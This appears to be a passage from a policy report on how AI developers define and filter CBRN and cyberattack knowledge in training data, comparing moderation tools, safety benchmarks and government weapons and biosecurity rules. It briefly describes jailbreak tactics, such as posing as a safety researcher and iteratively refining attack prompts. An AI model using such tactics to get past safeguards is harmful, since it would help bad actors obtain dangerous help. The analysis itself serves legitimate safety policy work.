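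Next they had GPT-4o grade three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Toxic pages made up 4.1 percent of Common Crawl, 2.1 percent of C4 and 3.9 percent of FineWeb. Toxic sexual pages made up 2.2 percent of Common Crawl but only 0.5 percent of C4, as one would expect because C4 was filtered using a list of rude words. The share of toxic pages about illegal activities hardly differed, at 0.8 percent and 0.7 percent, since pages that explain how to commit a crime do not necessarily contain rude words.

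The scheme is an improvement for the harms it covers, but none of its five categories is about weapons. The two nearest are hate and violence, where endorsing terrorism is Toxic, and illegal activities, where hacking accounts for a third of the Toxic pages. In both, the grade depends heavily on the page's apparent intent. A neutral paper on a dangerous pathogen doesn't promote harm, so it would probably be graded Topical at worst, and a developer following the scheme would keep it. Mendu and colleagues left it to later work to test how filtering data this way affects the trained model. Others have since borrowed categories from chatbot safety standards. Maini and colleagues, for example, use the MLCommons categories to count harmful text in their "data report cards".

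### Company policies in place of public tools

Large developers have increasingly filtered training data by their own policies. Google's developers wrote that for Gemini they "perform safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies" (quoted in Stranisci and Hardmeier). For Gemma, Google's family of smaller open models, the stated aim was to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances", which concerns how the model responds more than what it has learned. Neither passage defines "harmful" or "unsafe".

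*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* calls this "blackbox" filtering, because the developers don't disclose the criteria. One example it gives is filtering by "Meta's safety standards", which could equally mean Facebook's Community Standards or an internal document. If Meta used the Community Standards, the filter would have applied rules that depend heavily on a poster's purpose, which is often missing from a page in a training collection.

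Specialists sometimes describe the same developer's report differently. For Llama 3, *Toxicity of the Commons* reports that Meta removed pages from blocked sites, while Stranisci and Hardmeier report that Meta detected toxic text without removing it and used the information later. Both may be right about different steps. For Gopher, an early DeepMind model, *Toxicity of the Commons* identifies the filter as Google's SafeSearch, which mainly catches pornography, while Stranisci and Hardmeier identify it as Perspective. Because the two tools detect different things, the disagreement leaves readers unsure what kind of harm DeepMind was trying to remove.

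### OpenAI's Moderation API

OpenAI has been the most explicit about using a moderation tool on training data. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), a safety report published with the model, states that the company filtered the model's data with "our Moderation API and safety classifiers". (An API is a service that other programs can call.) The filters were meant to remove material "including CSAM, hateful content, violence, and CBRN". CSAM is child sexual abuse material, and CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The list puts these mass-casualty weapons alongside three ordinary concerns of content moderators.

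OpenAI's Moderation API is a free service that lets companies building products on language models check what users type and what the model answers. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, explain how OpenAI built it. They write that such a tool is needed because developers want assurance that a model will not produce what their policies forbid, and because customers may want to reduce "brand risk". The five main categories in their taxonomy were sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some categories were graded by severity, so that a call to kill the members of a group ranked above a claim that they are dishonest. The violence category covered content that depicts or shows support for physical violence. The taxonomy had no category for weapons or dangerous technical knowledge.

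OpenAI's Moderation API had no CBRN category when GPT-4o appeared. Seven weeks after publishing the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI announced two new categories in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). "Illicit" covers advice or instructions on wrongdoing (OpenAI's example is "how to shoplift"), and "illicit/violent" covers the same kind of advice where violence is involved. These brought the total to thirteen, counting subcategories, and the list has not changed since. In OpenAI's current documentation, *Moderation*, "illicit/violent" also covers references to "procuring a weapon", which is the closest any of the thirteen categories comes to CBRN.

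The tool also handles the new categories less well than some others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives each category a score that combines how many of the tool's flags are correct with how many of the relevant texts it finds, with 1 being perfect. Sexual content scores 0.95 and "illicit/violent" 0.73. The scores are not strictly comparable across categories, because some kinds of text are rarer in the test than others, but the tool evidently does best with sexual content, the oldest concern of online moderation.

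The "safety classifiers", rather than the published version of the Moderation API, therefore probably caught the CBRN material in GPT-4o's data. A year later OpenAI reported that for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, it had reused "the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o", which sounds like a separate set of filters. Neither statement defines CBRN material. OpenAI might have used a definition like the API's, which focuses on instructions for wrongdoing, or one that a biologist based on the knowledge a weapon-maker lacks. Filters based on these two definitions would remove very different documents, and outsiders cannot tell which definition OpenAI used.

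In 2024, OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4o system card that most of its effective mitigations came after pretraining, because filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms". This is a good reason not to rely on filtering against insults or threats, which depend heavily on who is speaking to whom. The reason is weaker for weapons knowledge that is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, though context matters a great deal for dual-use knowledge.

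### Which disclosures name CBRN?

Few developers that describe their data filters mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The table shows what OpenAI and Google have said about filtering data for particular models. A "no" in the last column means only that the company did not mention these weapons in its statement about filtering.

| Model | Tools named | Material named | CBRN named? |
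|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Internal classifiers and a word list | Erotic text | No |
| Gemini (2023) | Company policies | "Harmful content" | No |
| Gemma (2024) | Simple rules and classifiers | "Harmful or low-quality content" | No |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Moderation API and safety classifiers | Child sexual abuse material, hate, violence, CBRN | Yes |
| gpt-oss (2025) | CBRN filters from GPT-4o | Harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge | Yes |
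| GPT-5 (2025) | Moderation API and safety classifiers | Harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual content involving a minor | No |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Safety classifiers | Same as for GPT-5 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | "Data processing pipeline" | Personal information | No |

Even the brief GPT-4 entry is open to interpretation. *Dolma* (2024), the paper that introduced the Dolma dataset, summarises OpenAI's scattered remarks as describing a filter for documents that violated its usage policies, including erotic content, with classifiers modelled on those of Markov and colleagues. If that reading is right, OpenAI applied the Moderation API's categories to its training data at least a year before GPT-4o.

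OpenAI's later statements about filtering became vaguer. For GPT-5, OpenAI still named the Moderation API but gave only one example of what the filters were for, sexual content involving a minor. By GPT-5.5, in April 2026, it mentioned only "safety classifiers", and it kept that wording for GPT-5.6. The section on training data in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, which names only personal information as a target.

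OpenAI may still be filtering training data for CBRN material. It released GPT-5 and gpt-oss in the same month, August 2025, but mentioned CBRN filters only for gpt-oss. It had a reason to mention them there, since a company can no longer monitor users or block their requests once a model's weights are public. It may have thought the detail less important for GPT-5, which it runs on its own computers. Anthropic's practice is also unclear from its published work on removing CBRN material, because Chen and colleagues described an experiment, not how a released version of Claude was trained.

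European law has produced a little more information but no definitions. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". A separate entry covers content that is illegal under EU law, which the company may look for with keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching like PhotoDNA's. Most of the knowledge at issue here would not fall under that entry, since publishing a virology or chemistry paper is normally lawful.

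None of these statements mentions material that could help with a cyberattack. The omission is most striking for GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability. OpenAI uses that rating for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The safeguards it emphasises for this risk are restrictions on use, training against misuse, and monitoring, all of which apply to a model that already has the capability.

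## How do AI safety standards classify weapons and cyberattacks?

OpenAI does not define CBRN material in its statements about filtering, but a developer who needs a definition for a data filter can borrow a weapons category from one of several published standards. These standards mostly describe what a finished AI system might say or do. They disagree most about cyberattacks. AILuminate, the MLCommons test for chatbots, has a separate category for weapons of mass destruction but groups hacking with other nonviolent crimes. Lists from American and European authorities treat cyberattacks as a separate major risk.

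### The twelve categories of AILuminate

Ghosh and colleagues sort the hazards in a chatbot's responses into three groups:

- Physical hazards can lead to bodily harm. They are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Nonphysical hazards are unlikely to cause bodily harm but may lead to crime or other damage. They are nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property.
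- Contextual hazards matter only for some products. They are sexual content and specialised advice (about health, money, law or elections). A company whose chatbot is meant to produce erotica can leave sexual content out of the test.

Most of this list would be familiar to a Facebook moderator because it draws partly on existing moderation rules. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the categories were written for the trial version, published that year. The team consulted more than ten sets of community guidelines from trust-and-safety organisations, which write and enforce moderation rules. They also reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and interviewed 12 experts from civil society. A hazard could be included if it was illegal almost everywhere or posed a heightened risk to society or to individuals. Their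 examples of a heightened risk to society were election misinformation and information that helps someone develop indiscriminate weapons. The team did not have to rank the hazards by severity, because it only needed to decide whether each one belonged on the list.

"Indiscriminate Weapons (CBRNE)" covers five kinds of weapon, with an example of each: chemical (nerve gas), biological (anthrax), radiological (cobalt bombs), nuclear (fission bombs) and high-yield explosive (cluster munitions). The standard forbids help with all five, so it doesn't have to distinguish between them, although they differ greatly in how many people they can kill and in what stops people from making them. A fission bomb, for example, requires nuclear material, which a chatbot can't supply, so good advice would probably remove less of the obstacle than it would for a biological weapon. A developer who used the category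 to filter training data would still have to work out which knowledge matters for each weapon.

### What a chatbot may say about weapons

Under the standard, a chatbot may describe these weapons but not "enable, encourage, or endorse" their creation. The same three verbs appear in the rules on violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes and self-harm. The rule on child sexual exploitation is stricter and forbids even describing the abuse. That makes sense if the worry is the content itself, since a description of child abuse can be harmful just by existing, unlike a description of a nuclear test.

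Vidgen and colleagues define the three verbs. A response encourages an action if it states or implies that somebody should do it. It enables the action if it gives information about it that "materially exceeds common knowledge". It endorses the action, in a less familiar sense of the word, if it gives material information to a user who has indicated that they intend to go ahead. The same facts may therefore be acceptable to give to one user but not to another.

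How a response about weapons is classified depends largely on what counts as common knowledge. Under version 1.0's guidance for annotators, the people who label responses, a chatbot may give information that is "generic, high level, and too indirect to be actionable", much as a search engine would, unless the user shows malicious intent. Information is not common knowledge just because it can be found online. Ghosh and colleagues give bomb-making recipes as an example of hazardous material that is still on the internet but that chatbots should avoid discussing.

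A response can exceed common knowledge by discussing classified, nonpublic or obscure matters, or by combining available information into "a plan of action". Either breaks the standard if it enables dangerous activity, even if the user seems innocent. The rule about plans addresses a real danger, because a person could find every necessary fact in a library and still not know which ones matter or in what order to use them. The rule is hard to apply to training data, though, because the model combines the information later.

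The guidance also tells annotators to assume benign intent. They tend to mark ambiguous content as benign, and they flag borderline cases for further review when they can't decide. This suits a consumer chatbot, because most people who ask about poison have a harmless reason, such as researching a novel or worrying about a pet, and refusing them all would frustrate them. The presumption is harder to defend when a single mistake could help somebody kill thousands of people. When O'Brien and colleagues filtered training data, they leaned toward treating ambiguous content as harmful.

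The standard also makes an exception for fiction. A chatbot may write a scene in which one bank robber urges another to go through with a robbery, even though it may not urge a user to rob a bank. The exception covers encouragement, so it would not obviously excuse a character who recited a working recipe for a weapon.

### How MLCommons grades a chatbot

MLCommons uses a group of language models to classify whether each response breaks the rules, and people check a small sample. Some of these models were trained on examples labelled by majority vote among three annotators. The developers tuned the system to let few bad responses through, so it wrongly fails many good ones and is stricter in practice than the annotators.

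MLCommons had psychiatric specialists at Stanford label responses about suicide and self-harm to catch problems that "the average human annotator may miss". Average annotators may also struggle to tell whether a paragraph of chemistry goes beyond common knowledge.

A chatbot's overall grade depends on the percentage of its responses that break the rules, and every violation counts the same. The top grade, "Excellent", allows at most 0.1 percent, or twelve responses in an official test of 12,000 prompts. The overall grade would be the same whether those twelve responses libelled people or gave instructions for making a nerve agent. The chatbot's separate grade for weapons would reveal the nerve agent instructions, since twelve failures in a thousand prompts is 1.2 percent.

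The prompts are written to resemble those of malicious or vulnerable users who ask directly or know a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. The test doesn't cover experts who keep adjusting an attack until it works. In one exploratory study, PRISM Eval, a company that tests AI systems, raised the success rate of its attacking prompts from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. Each prompt in the standard test also gets only one response, but a person trying to build a weapon would probably ask many questions over months.

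Version 0.5 also did not test whether a chatbot gives people knowledge and skills that are not directly harmful but could help them cause harm. Vidgen and colleagues call these the "building blocks" of causing harm. Their example is a question about how to convince people that you are right, which a salesman or a predator might ask. Nobody can tell from the question who is asking, so they used only clear-cut prompts. They also kept specialist terms out of the prompts so that they could publish them safely. These choices were sensible for a public test of chatbots, but much of what a weapon-maker has to learn is ordinary laboratory technique, which the test would have left out.

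MLCommons has since expanded the test without changing the number of categories. MLCommons describes AILuminate as a family of benchmarks, with safety tests in English, French and Chinese and a separate test of jailbreaks, all covering twelve hazards. Version 1.1 still tests one prompt and one response at a time, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*

### Hacking beside vandalism

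AILuminate's category of nonviolent crimes covers crimes against people, such as threats and labour trafficking, as well as financial, property, drug, weapons and cyber crimes. Its examples of property crime are vandalism, theft and arson. Its only example of a weapons crime is illegal gun-making, and its only example of a cybercrime is "hacking". Version 0.5 did not mention hacking among its nonviolent crimes.

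When testing a chatbot, it hardly matters which category hacking is put in, because annotators only have to decide whether a response is unacceptable under some category, without saying which. If a chatbot helped somebody cut off a hospital's power, one annotator might consider it a violent crime and another a nonviolent one, but both would judge the response unacceptable.

A developer filtering training data out of concern about mass casualties might filter only for AILuminate's physical hazards, and would then miss hacking, which AILuminate groups with nonviolent crimes. Filtering for all nonviolent crimes would catch hacking, but also a lot of text about shoplifting and graffiti. The category also mentions neither the scale of an attack nor the skill involved, so it wouldn't help the developer distinguish an attack on a national power grid from a teenager guessing a classmate's password.

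### What moderation tools covered in 2024

AILuminate at least has a category for weapons of mass destruction. Many moderation tools had none when Vidgen and colleagues compared their draft taxonomy with 17 others, looking for the closest match to each of their categories. The table shows their results for nine commercial or freely available tools and includes the hate category for comparison.

| Tool | Closest to "Indiscriminate Weapons (CBRNE)" | Closest to "Hate" |
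|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | Violence and hate; criminal planning | Violence and hate |
| ActiveFence | Graphic violence | Hate speech |
| OpenAI Moderation API | Violence | Hateful content |
| Azure AI Content Safety | None | Hate and fairness |
| Detoxify | None | Identity attack |
| Hive | None | Hate; bullying |
| Perspective | None | Identity attack |
| Salesforce Safety-flan-t5 | None | Several, including hate and profanity |
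| Writer | None | Several, including insult and identity attack |

Every tool had something for hate, but six of the nine had nothing for these weapons. The other three had categories concerned mainly with violence, which is a loose match, since a dry set of technical instructions need not depict or support any violence. (OpenAI had not yet added its "illicit" categories.)

The matching also involved some judgement. Vidgen and colleagues matched OpenAI's violence category to both violent crimes and weapons, but matched Azure's only to violent crimes. They placed Hive's "weapons" category with nonviolent crimes. Other researchers might have counted five or seven tools without a counterpart. Still, none of the nine tools had a category that named chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

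Two of the research taxonomies in the comparison did include chemical and biological weapons. HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, had a category for chemical and biological weapons and drugs. A study of AI companies' acceptable use policies, which set out what customers may not do, found bans on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and on "gain of function" research, meaning experiments that give an organism new abilities. Some AI companies were already forbidding their customers to work on such weapons while popular moderation tools had no category for detecting that work.

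### Lists from governments

In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published a list of twelve risks for organisations that make or use generative AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) has separate entries for weapons, violent or hateful content, and cyberattacks. The weapons entry, "CBRN Information or Capabilities", covers easier access to harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and help with designing them. The "Information Security" entry covers lower barriers to cyberattacks, including through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws. This is much closer to what developers now fear than the single word "hacking", but the entry also includes attacks on AI systems, such as theft of a model's weights.

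An AILuminate annotator looks at a single response, but NIST recommends considering the obstacles an attacker faces. How much danger a model adds depends on which obstacles matter most, such as a lack of information, and how well the model helps people overcome them. NIST noted that making and using chemical or biological agents would continue to require expertise, materials and facilities. It also cited research in which language models gave attackers minimal help beyond what a search engine could. That research tested models from 2024 and earlier, so it is a poor guide to today's models, but NIST's recommendation still applies.

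Commenting on NIST's draft, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) objected that the name of the weapons entry, "CBRN Information", was too broad. Any history of the Manhattan Project, for example, contains information related to nuclear weapons. The centre also thought that the draft said too little about capabilities. It was less worried about easier access to information than about what might happen as models improved and people connected them to specialised AI tools or automated laboratory equipment. NIST added "or Capabilities" to the name in the final version.

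The European Union's list is much shorter. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, names four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The list does not include hate speech or pornography. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) summarises the first two risks as "CBRN uplift" and "large-scale cyber offence". "Uplift" means the extra help that a model gives an attacker, and "large-scale" excludes small attacks.

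Waibl and colleagues used the EU code's list of risks to help build a test of 33 moderation systems, which screen what users ask and what models answer. They kept three of the code's four risks, dropping loss of control because it did not apply to such systems. They then added eight categories from earlier taxonomies, including hate speech, sexual content, privacy and self-harm, and tested each of the eleven categories with a hundred harmful prompts. This is a fair way to test a general-purpose filter, but it gives the EU's gravest risks the same weight as the other categories.

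### Counting what the rules cover

Another approach is to compile what governments and companies already restrict. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) lists 314 specific risks, drawn from a line-by-line reading of eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. It groups these risks into 45 broader categories, then 16, then four. Weapons come under "Content Safety Risks", with hate speech, erotica and self-harm. Cyberattacks come under "System & Operational Risks", where the paper sorts them by whether they damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system.

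*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* excludes the documents that bear most directly on catastrophic risk. These are the policies, often called responsible scaling policies, that several AI companies use to decide whether to release a model based on its capabilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The paper leaves them out because its main purpose is to compare companies' legal prohibitions with those of governments. Its taxonomy is therefore a good record of forbidden uses but a poor record of which capabilities companies consider dangerous.

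In *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues checked how many of the 45 broader categories three existing benchmarks covered. SALAD-Bench covered 71 percent, HEx-PHI 51 percent and HarmBench 26 percent, although HarmBench was the only one of the three with a focus on CBRN risks. Each category counts equally, so a benchmark that ignored weapons would lose one forty-fifth of the total, the same as one that ignored academic dishonesty. Zeng and colleagues were particularly concerned about the omission of automated decisions on matters such as lending, housing and criminal justice.

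Broader coverage isn't always better. AIR 2024 notes that some of the risks in Chinese companies' policies, such as "subverting state power", reflect official censorship. A developer who filtered training data for all 314 risks would remove a good deal of political writing and still have no definition of the knowledge that a would-be weapon-maker lacks.

### The product-safety defence

AILuminate was built for a different purpose, which is a reasonable answer to much of this criticism. Peter Mattson of MLCommons said in AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) that the benchmark is aimed at "AI product safety", meaning hazards to the users of AI systems or from them, and described this as "near-term, practical, business value oriented". Ghosh and colleagues also say that they do not attempt to assess the risk of actual harm. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers has good reason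 to care about libel and careless medical advice, because it is far more likely to encounter these than a customer planning to make anthrax.

This is a good defence against complaints about training data. MLCommons offered its categories as a way to judge AI responses, and anyone who applies them to documents is responsible for checking that they work for documents. That includes Maini and colleagues, who use them in their data report cards, and any developer who builds a filter on the categories.

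The defence is weaker where the standard's makers claim more for the standard. Vidgen and colleagues begin their case for safety testing with harms that range from scams to "existential threats like biowarfare". Ghosh and colleagues designed the overall grade partly for nontechnical people asking, "Should I release this system?" For a very capable model, the answer should depend heavily on whether it could help somebody make a weapon, and a good average over twelve categories can't show that. Ghosh and colleagues do warn that no evaluation can guarantee safety, but a hurried reader is likely to remember the grade rather than the warning.

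The same defence does not work for NIST, because it recommends applying its categories to training data. One of its suggested actions is to assess the data for "harmful bias, intellectual property infringement, data privacy violations, obscenity, extremism, violence, or CBRN information". This groups weapons with offensive content, although NIST's list of risks separates them. It also mentions only information about weapons, although the listed risk includes capabilities, and it leaves out cyberattacks. An organisation could follow the advice by counting the documents that mention anthrax, without checking whether any would help someone use it.

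## How do weapons and biosecurity rules classify dangerous knowledge?

Governments were deciding what might help someone make a weapon decades before anyone filtered training data. Their hazard taxonomies sort things by what they contribute to a weapon or dangerous capability, so they are an obvious place to look for a better definition than "CBRN information". However, most of these rules control something other than documents, such as the chemicals a factory makes, a country's intended use of them, or the experiments a laboratory proposes. A developer who borrows such a rule must work out how it applies to text.

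### Lists of materials

The simplest rules are lists. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, has three lists, called schedules, of toxic chemicals and precursors (the ingredients for making them) that need monitoring. The *Annex on Chemicals*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, gives the criteria for each schedule. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons or easily could be, and that have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that also pose a risk but that industry may make in large quantities.

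The schedules therefore take account of a chemical's ordinary usefulness as well as its danger. A developer filtering training data has to weigh the same two things, because removing every page about a common industrial chemical would leave a model with much less legitimate knowledge than removing every page about a nerve agent with no other use.

The Australia Group, an informal group of countries founded in 1985, keeps five lists of goods whose export its members agree to control. The lists cover chemical precursors, equipment for making chemicals, equipment for biology, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes them as "de facto international standards". Representatives of 42 countries and the European Union attended the group's anniversary meeting (Australia Group, 2025).

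The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) puts viruses in alphabetical order, starting with African horse sickness virus, and has a single entry for the whole Ebola genus. The order does not indicate which viruses could kill the most people. A developer who searched training data for these names would treat a vet's advice about African horse sickness and a paper on Ebola the same way.

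The United States also has a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe risk to people, animals or plants. Laboratories must register to possess them and keep the most dangerous ones physically secure, and the law bars some people from possessing them. The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, published in 2004, expected these rules to make it somewhat harder for terrorists to get pathogens from American laboratories. The rules control the agents themselves, so scientists normally don't need permission under them to publish a paper about a select agent.

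Lists appeal to developers because searching for names takes little computation and two people using the same list will get the same result. O'Brien and colleagues began their filtering with a search for biological terms. But the names of dangerous agents also appear in news reports, hospital guidance and history books, while a page on a difficult laboratory technique may not name any agent.

Lists can also become outdated. Soviet scientists developed a family of nerve agents called Novichok during the Cold War, but the agents were not on any schedule in 2018, when somebody used one to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. Kimball reported in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* that the treaty's members agreed to add them in November 2019, after Russia initially objected. This first update to the schedules took effect in June 2020. A developer who built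 a word list from the schedules in 2019 would have missed Novichok, even though newspapers around the world had already reported on it.

Politics may not have been the only obstacle. Adding Novichok put very little burden on industry. Australia's safeguards office (ASNO) reported in *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997* that it had found no past or present interest in producing or using these chemicals in the country. A substance can also be listed because it resembles one already controlled. According to the Federal Register (2024), the American government's official journal, the Australia Group listed a toxin called neosaxitoxin partly because its effects resembled those of toxins the group already controlled, though someone had to study the toxin first.

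### Tests of purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibited the use of Novichok agents as weapons even before they were added to its schedules. The treaty's annex states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that any toxic chemical or precursor counts as a weapon unless someone has made, stored or used it for a purpose the treaty allows. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, defines the permitted purposes and forbids all others, so nobody has to predict every way of misusing a chemical.

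The same substance can therefore be legal or illegal depending on what people do with it. Chlorine is not on any schedule, and water companies use it to kill germs. It becomes a chemical weapon if somebody releases it to choke people. Police may use tear gas to control riots, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare.

A purpose test works for chemicals partly because officials can look for evidence of the purpose. Under the OPCW's "Principle of Consistency", the type and quantity of a toxic chemical that a country holds must suit its peaceful use. If a factory needs one tonne of a chemical but has a hundred, its owners would have to explain the excess.

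A document in a training collection offers no such evidence. The chemist who wrote it probably had a peaceful purpose, but some people who later question the model may not. Even apparent purpose, which platform moderators go by, is a poor guide, since a model could learn a technique from a journal article and explain it to anyone who asked. A filter therefore cannot apply the general purpose criterion to text, though the criterion is a good definition of a chemical weapon.

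### Categories of experiment

*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* is better known as the Fink report, after Gerald Fink, the geneticist who chaired the committee behind it. The committee worried that terrorists might steal a dangerous pathogen, but also that published research might help them create a new one. Securing laboratories would not prevent the second of these, so the National Academies committee identified seven classes of experiment for experts to review before scientists carried them out or published them in full. These were experiments that would:

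- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs;
- make a pathogen cause worse disease, or make a harmless microbe cause disease;
- help a pathogen spread more easily;
- change which species a pathogen can infect;
- help an agent escape detection;
- help turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

These categories describe what a piece of work would achieve, so they apply whether or not the pathogen is on a list and whatever the scientist intends. A biologist could also apply them to a paper, because papers usually report what an experiment achieved. Of the older schemes, this one comes closest to what a data filter needs.

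The committee's list still leaves gaps. Six of its seven classes concern changes to an agent, but an unmodified natural pathogen can also be dangerous. Only the last class, weaponisation, clearly covers text about how to use an existing agent. The committee also limited the list to microbes and the substances they produce, and expected that others would need to expand it.

### From lists to consequences

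Twenty years later, the American government combined experiment categories with lists. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) divided the research it covered into two categories. Research belonged in Category 1 if it met three conditions:

1. It involved an agent on certain lists, including the list of select agents.
2. Experts could reasonably anticipate one of nine outcomes from it.
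3. Somebody could misuse the results to pose a significant threat, with little or no modification.

Most of the nine outcomes came from the Fink report. The policy narrowed weaponisation to making an agent more stable or easier to disperse, and added two outcomes: making toxins more poisonous or creating new ones, and making people, animals or plants more susceptible to an agent.

Category 2 covered experiments that might produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, meaning one that scientists had made more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity. Any pathogen counted, whether or not it was named on a list, if it was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill, or if an experiment might turn it into one that would. The category normally excluded disease surveillance, vaccine testing and work on antiviral drugs.

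Requiring both a dangerous agent and a dangerous outcome would help a developer avoid false positives. A nursing manual may discuss Ebola throughout, but it does not explain how to make the virus spread more easily. However, judging the outcome requires an understanding of the science. The policy defined "reasonably anticipated" as what people with relevant expertise would expect "with a non-trivial likelihood", and the average person labelling web pages does not have that expertise.

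This policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied biosafety practitioners' views of the 2024 policy, describe it as introduced "and then quickly rescinded".

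The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It defined this as research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, could have significant consequences for society, and seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes. The list differs slightly from the Fink report's seven because it combines some outcomes, such as drug resistance and escaping detection, and adds the re-creation of extinct pathogens. (The Fink committee had put the synthesis of smallpox under weaponisation.) The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* noted that the order's outcomes resembled those in earlier policies. American officials have changed the rules several times since 2004, but their idea of what makes an experiment dangerous has stayed much the same.

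The replacement came more than ten months late, in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research. They may fund research that only might lead to one of the seven outcomes, but only after an independent body reviews it. The policy is meant to replace a "list-based approach" with a "risk-based approach". Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, similarly contrasts the older frameworks' limited list of pathogens with the new focus on the consequences of research. The change is smaller than these descriptions suggest, because Category 2 of the 2024 policy already applied to unlisted pathogens.

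Focusing on consequences lets the policy cover things that nobody has made yet, such as mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. A list of existing pathogens could not include them.

This approach requires more judgement. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, says the policy replaces several "complex and subjective" standards with "a single, clear standard". But the new definition of research that has "the potential" for a bad outcome repeats the 2024 definition of "reasonably anticipated" almost word for word, so scientists still have to decide what experts would expect. That may be manageable for a few hundred grant proposals, but no panel of experts could read a whole collection of AI training data.

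Neither policy does much to regulate AI. The 2024 policy only encouraged institutions to review computer models that could directly enable the design of a new agent, and to consider how to share the associated data responsibly. The 2026 policy does not prohibit "purely computational" research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves people or institutions on a government list of foreign concerns. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House would instead convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology.

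The policy lists "an information hazard" among the possible consequences of research and directs scientists to consider "informational" risks, but it defines neither term. It would also place few limits on most AI developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* notes that some American rules on this kind of research apply only to select agents and others only to federally funded work. A private company that trains a language model on virology papers usually neither handles select agents nor does federally funded work.

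### Secret and published information

American law goes much further in controlling information about nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "Restricted Data" means all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. Lawyers describe Restricted Data as "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them.

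In 1979 the government tried to apply this rule to Howard Morland, a journalist who had written an article for *The Progressive* magazine about how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no access to secret documents and had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. A court temporarily stopped the magazine from publishing the article, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The courts never settled whether the government can treat information as secret when a private citizen works it out from public sources.

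A language model might do what Morland did, and much faster. Restricted Data is one of the few legal categories that could cover a dangerous conclusion drawn from harmless facts, but a developer can't easily filter training data by it. Much of the detailed guidance on what remains secret is itself secret, so employees without a security clearance can't reliably tell whether a page contains Restricted Data. The category also gives developers no way to identify which public pages would help a model reach a secret conclusion.

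Biology has no equivalent. The Fink committee endorsed a 1985 Reagan administration directive that the results of basic research should be as unrestricted as possible, with formal classification as the only means of control. The committee opposed a looser category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology because it thought vague categories would discourage scientists from working on defences against biological weapons, which it considered a greater danger than accidentally publishing something harmful. It preferred to let scientific journals review papers voluntarily.

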